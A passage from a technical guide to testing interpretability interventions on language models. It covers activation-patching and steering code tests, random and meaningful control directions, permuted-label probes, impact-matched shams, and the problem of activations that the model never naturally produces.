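own = run(corrupted, lambda h: b["site"])
full = run(corrupted, lambda h: a["site"])
s = run(clean, steer)
moved = s["next"] - a["next"]

assert torch.equal(own["logits"], b["logits"])
assert torch.equal(full["logits"], a["logits"])
assert torch.equal(s["logits"][:, :3], a["logits"][:, :3])
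assert torch.allclose(moved[0, 3], c * v, atol=1e-3)
assert moved[:, :3].abs().max() == 0 and moved[:, 4:].abs().max() == 0
assert s["calls"] == 1
with torch.no_grad():
    assert torch.equal(model(clean).logits, plain)
```

Most of the comparisons are exact because the runs have the same shapes and number format. A test that patches activations from a batch into a prompt that runs alone needs a tolerance.

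Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, tested a model that chooses between options. Patching a layer with its own activations changed the output by exactly 0.0, but their rewritten attention code matched the original model's logits only to within 0.00006. The model is an encoder, in which each token also attends to later tokens, so the test on earlier positions would not apply to it.

A hook that never fires also passes the self-patch test, so the suite also needs the whole-layer patch. Both patching tests pass if the code consistently uses the wrong layer. The measurement at the next layer catches that error, because passing through another layer changes the vector. *RouteVerify* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts models, treats a failed self-patch as a reason to discard the corresponding results. It also notes that a pass validates only the implementation and doesn't show that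 the patched component is unimportant.

A steering run with strength zero is a similar test. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses one to measure differences between the software that produced the original responses and the software that steers. But if the hook returns early when the strength is zero, the test skips the code that adds the steering vector.

The measured change depends on the type of intervention. Zavattari and colleagues set an activation's projection on a direction d of length 1 to a target t:

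```
h' = h + (t − h · d) d
```

After this edit, h' · d should equal t, and the component at right angles to d should be unchanged. For interventions on routing, *RouteVerify* checks that the model used the experts implied by the patched scores. In one dataset, all 256 recorded cases per model passed. In GPT-OSS, patching changed the selected experts in only 49 of 64 cases, which the patched scores alone would not have shown.

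Tests need to count a hook's calls and its edits separately. Senthil Kumar's hook ran in every forward pass but was meant to edit only the first, so counting its calls could not have shown whether it edited the right pass. The last test should also cover a run that fails halfway.

The tests should compare raw logits instead of summary scores. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) clips the normalised patching score to between 0 and 1, which allows confidence intervals to be calculated without further assumptions. But a faulty whole-layer patch with a raw score of 1.3 would then score 1 and appear to restore the clean behaviour perfectly.

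nnterp's loading tests, finite-difference tests of gradients and the comparison of cached with uncached generation belong in the same suite.

### Random directions and random heads

A researcher can draw a wrong conclusion even when the code is correct. If a steering vector changes a model's answer, the researcher needs to know whether other vectors of the same size would have changed it too.

Zavattari and colleagues used two targets for the projection. Suppose its average is −4 when the model asks and 2 when it acts. The milder target is 2, the average for actions. The stronger one adds the gap between the averages again, which gives 8. These are the shares of needless questions that became actions:

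| Model | Milder target | Stronger target | Random directions, milder target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20% | 97% | 0 of 74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 83% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 20% | 72% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16% | 95% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 100% | 0 of 24 |

The random directions are a weaker control than they seem. The team never tested them with the stronger target. Questions and actions also have nearly the same average projection along a random direction, so setting the projection to that average barely moves the activation. The team acknowledges this and says that the control tests the patching code, not the effect of an equally large change to the activation. They didn't record how far each intervention moved the activations.

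A random vector of equal length is easy to make:

```python
r = torch.randn_like(v)
r *= v.norm() / r.norm()
```

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used such vectors when steering a model that assesses earthquake damage from photographs. Adding a "fear" direction raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%. Neither random directions of the same length nor a "happiness" direction had a significant effect. The test set contained only 37 unsafe buildings, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects.

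Meaningful alternatives like the happiness direction are often a harder test than random ones. Zavattari and colleagues built a "style" direction from the difference between telling the model to always ask and telling it to never ask. With the milder target on Gemma, the style direction removed all 76 needless questions, while the probe's direction removed 9. The probe's direction would have looked special if they had compared it only with random directions. Shih and colleagues likewise compared their steering vector with one from another task, rescaled to the same length.

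A control for patching can change the source prompt or the component being patched. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a source prompt with the same rule but different random tokens. If the patch still restores the behaviour, the restored information can't depend on the particular tokens. The study also patches an equal number of random attention heads from outside the proposed circuit. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) uses one random head, fixed for the whole run, so its control can't show how much the effect varies between random heads.

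### Permuted labels

A probe with thousands of inputs and few examples can find patterns that are due to chance. To measure this, a researcher shuffles the labels, trains the probe again and tests it on held-out examples, where it should perform at chance. Zavattari and colleagues average five such runs.

Ferrara trained probes to detect whether a hook had altered a model's activations, then retrained each probe 200 times with shuffled labels. The 95th percentile of the shuffled runs' scores was 12.5 points above chance. The real probes scored 45.8 and 25.0 points above chance, and no shuffled run reached the score of its corresponding real probe.

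The original pass criterion required every shuffled result to stay within 10 points of chance. The test failed with both 5 shuffles, where the largest deviation was 12.5 points, and 200 shuffles, where it was 22.9. Each test had only 48 examples, so a standard deviation of about 7 points is normal, and more shuffles make an extreme result more likely. Ferrara reports the failure and explains that the real result should be compared with a percentile of the shuffled results.

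### Shams and perturbations of equal impact

Ferrara's August 2026 study asked models whether their own computation had been altered. Each altered run was paired with a sham, in which the model received the same item and question but the code changed nothing. A model that always answers "yes" is right on every altered run but wrong on every sham, so it scores at chance instead of appearing to detect every intervention.

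A model might also detect general disruption without detecting the specific change. Comparison with random vectors of equal length doesn't fully rule this out. According to Ferrara, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses, so it usually disturbs the output less than a meaningful vector of the same length.

Ferrara's solution is to adjust the random vector's strength until it has the same impact on the output. The protocol measures impact by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the change, which is zero if they are identical:

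| Model | Intervention | Random direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | 0.231 | −1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.057 | 0.080 | +40% |

The impact matching worked for Qwen but overshot for Mistral, and the other six models had only random directions of unit length as controls. Ferrara therefore claims an impact-matched control only for Qwen. Even with equal average impact, the two perturbations can change different tokens.

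Because the models failed to detect the interventions, Ferrara also needed evidence that the procedure could register a successful detection. Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report this kind of change, and the copy correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs.

### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can pass every code test and still put the model into a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three common methods: adding an average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and swapping learned directions between runs. With each method, the altered activations were further from natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

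Mixing parts of two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first entry of one with the second entry of the other gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and lies outside the circle. Copying a complete activation avoids this problem, although its combination with the activations at other positions may still not occur naturally.

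Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to show why this matters. It has four inputs and three units, and it recognises class A if the units' sum is above zero:

```
unit 1 = ReLU(0.75 x1 + 0.25 x2 + 0.5 x4 − 0.5)
unit 2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.5)
unit 3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)
```

The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the two class-B activations gives:

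| Activation | Units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted activations count as class A, as a researcher would hope. But the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. This result would seem to confirm an explanation of how the circuit recognises class A, even though the circuit normally uses other units. The second works through unit 1, as one of the natural class-A inputs does.

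Grant and colleagues point out that the effect disappears if they move the shifted activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the nearest mixture is the class-A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), whose sum is also zero, and the circuit therefore doesn't classify it as class A.

Unnatural activations are sometimes harmless. If the next matrix maps the unnatural part to zero, that part can't affect the output. Whether they are harmful also depends on the claim. A researcher who only wants to know which directions change the answer can accept larger departures from natural activations than one who wants to know which units the model normally uses.

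Testing an intervention in only one context can miss some of its effects. With the first shifted activation, an extended version of the circuit gives the expected answer until another input exceeds 0.75, then switches to a third class. With natural activations, it doesn't switch until that input exceeds 1.25.

### A distance test with arbitrary thresholds

*reward-lens* turns these ideas into an automatic check. It collects activations from ordinary text, calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measures how far a patched activation a is from them:

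```
D = sqrt((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))
```

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if natural activations vary little in that direction. The library flags an activation if D is above 2. It then labels the divergence harmless if the patch changes the result by less than 10% of the original difference between the two runs, and "pernicious" otherwise. If more than 30% of components are pernicious, it marks the whole experiment unreliable.

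The threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number, where about 95% of normally distributed values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. But D grows with the number of dimensions. For normally distributed activations of width 4,096, as in the models *reward-lens* was tested on, a typical natural activation has:

```
D ≈ sqrt(4096) = 64
```

With the formula as published, the test would flag almost every natural activation. Only the 10% rule would then distinguish between components, and it would label exactly the components with large effects as pernicious. The covariance matrix also can't be inverted without some correction if the researcher has fewer activations than dimensions.

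A better threshold is the 99th percentile of the distances for natural activations that the researcher did not use to calculate μ and Σ. The choice of percentile is still arbitrary, but it sets the false alarm rate, here about 1% of natural activations.

Distance also can't show whether a deviation matters. In Grant and colleagues' circuit, the shifted activation triggers unit 3 even though it is closer to the class-A average than both real class-A activations are (a Euclidean distance of 0.5, compared with 0.71). *reward-lens* describes its check as only a partial mitigation.

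Grant and colleagues propose a behavioural test instead. It estimates the range of natural activations from the nearest examples, isolates the part of the patched activation outside that range, and adds this part to other natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a set tolerance, the divergence counts as harmless. The researcher must choose the tolerance, the number of examples and the number of dimensions, and the test can miss effects in contexts outside its dataset.

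Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent divergence by training the direction-learning method to keep altered activations close to natural ones. On artificial data, this reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They warn that smaller divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

Testing an intervention at natural strength requires no such threshold. Shih and colleagues rescale a steering vector to the size of the change that a correct prompt causes. In the Pisa study, the milder target was a typical value for episodes in which the model acted, and only Phi-4 usually switched to acting at that value. The other four models had to be pushed well past it. Their high success rates show that the direction can control the decision, but are weaker evidence that the models normally use it to decide.
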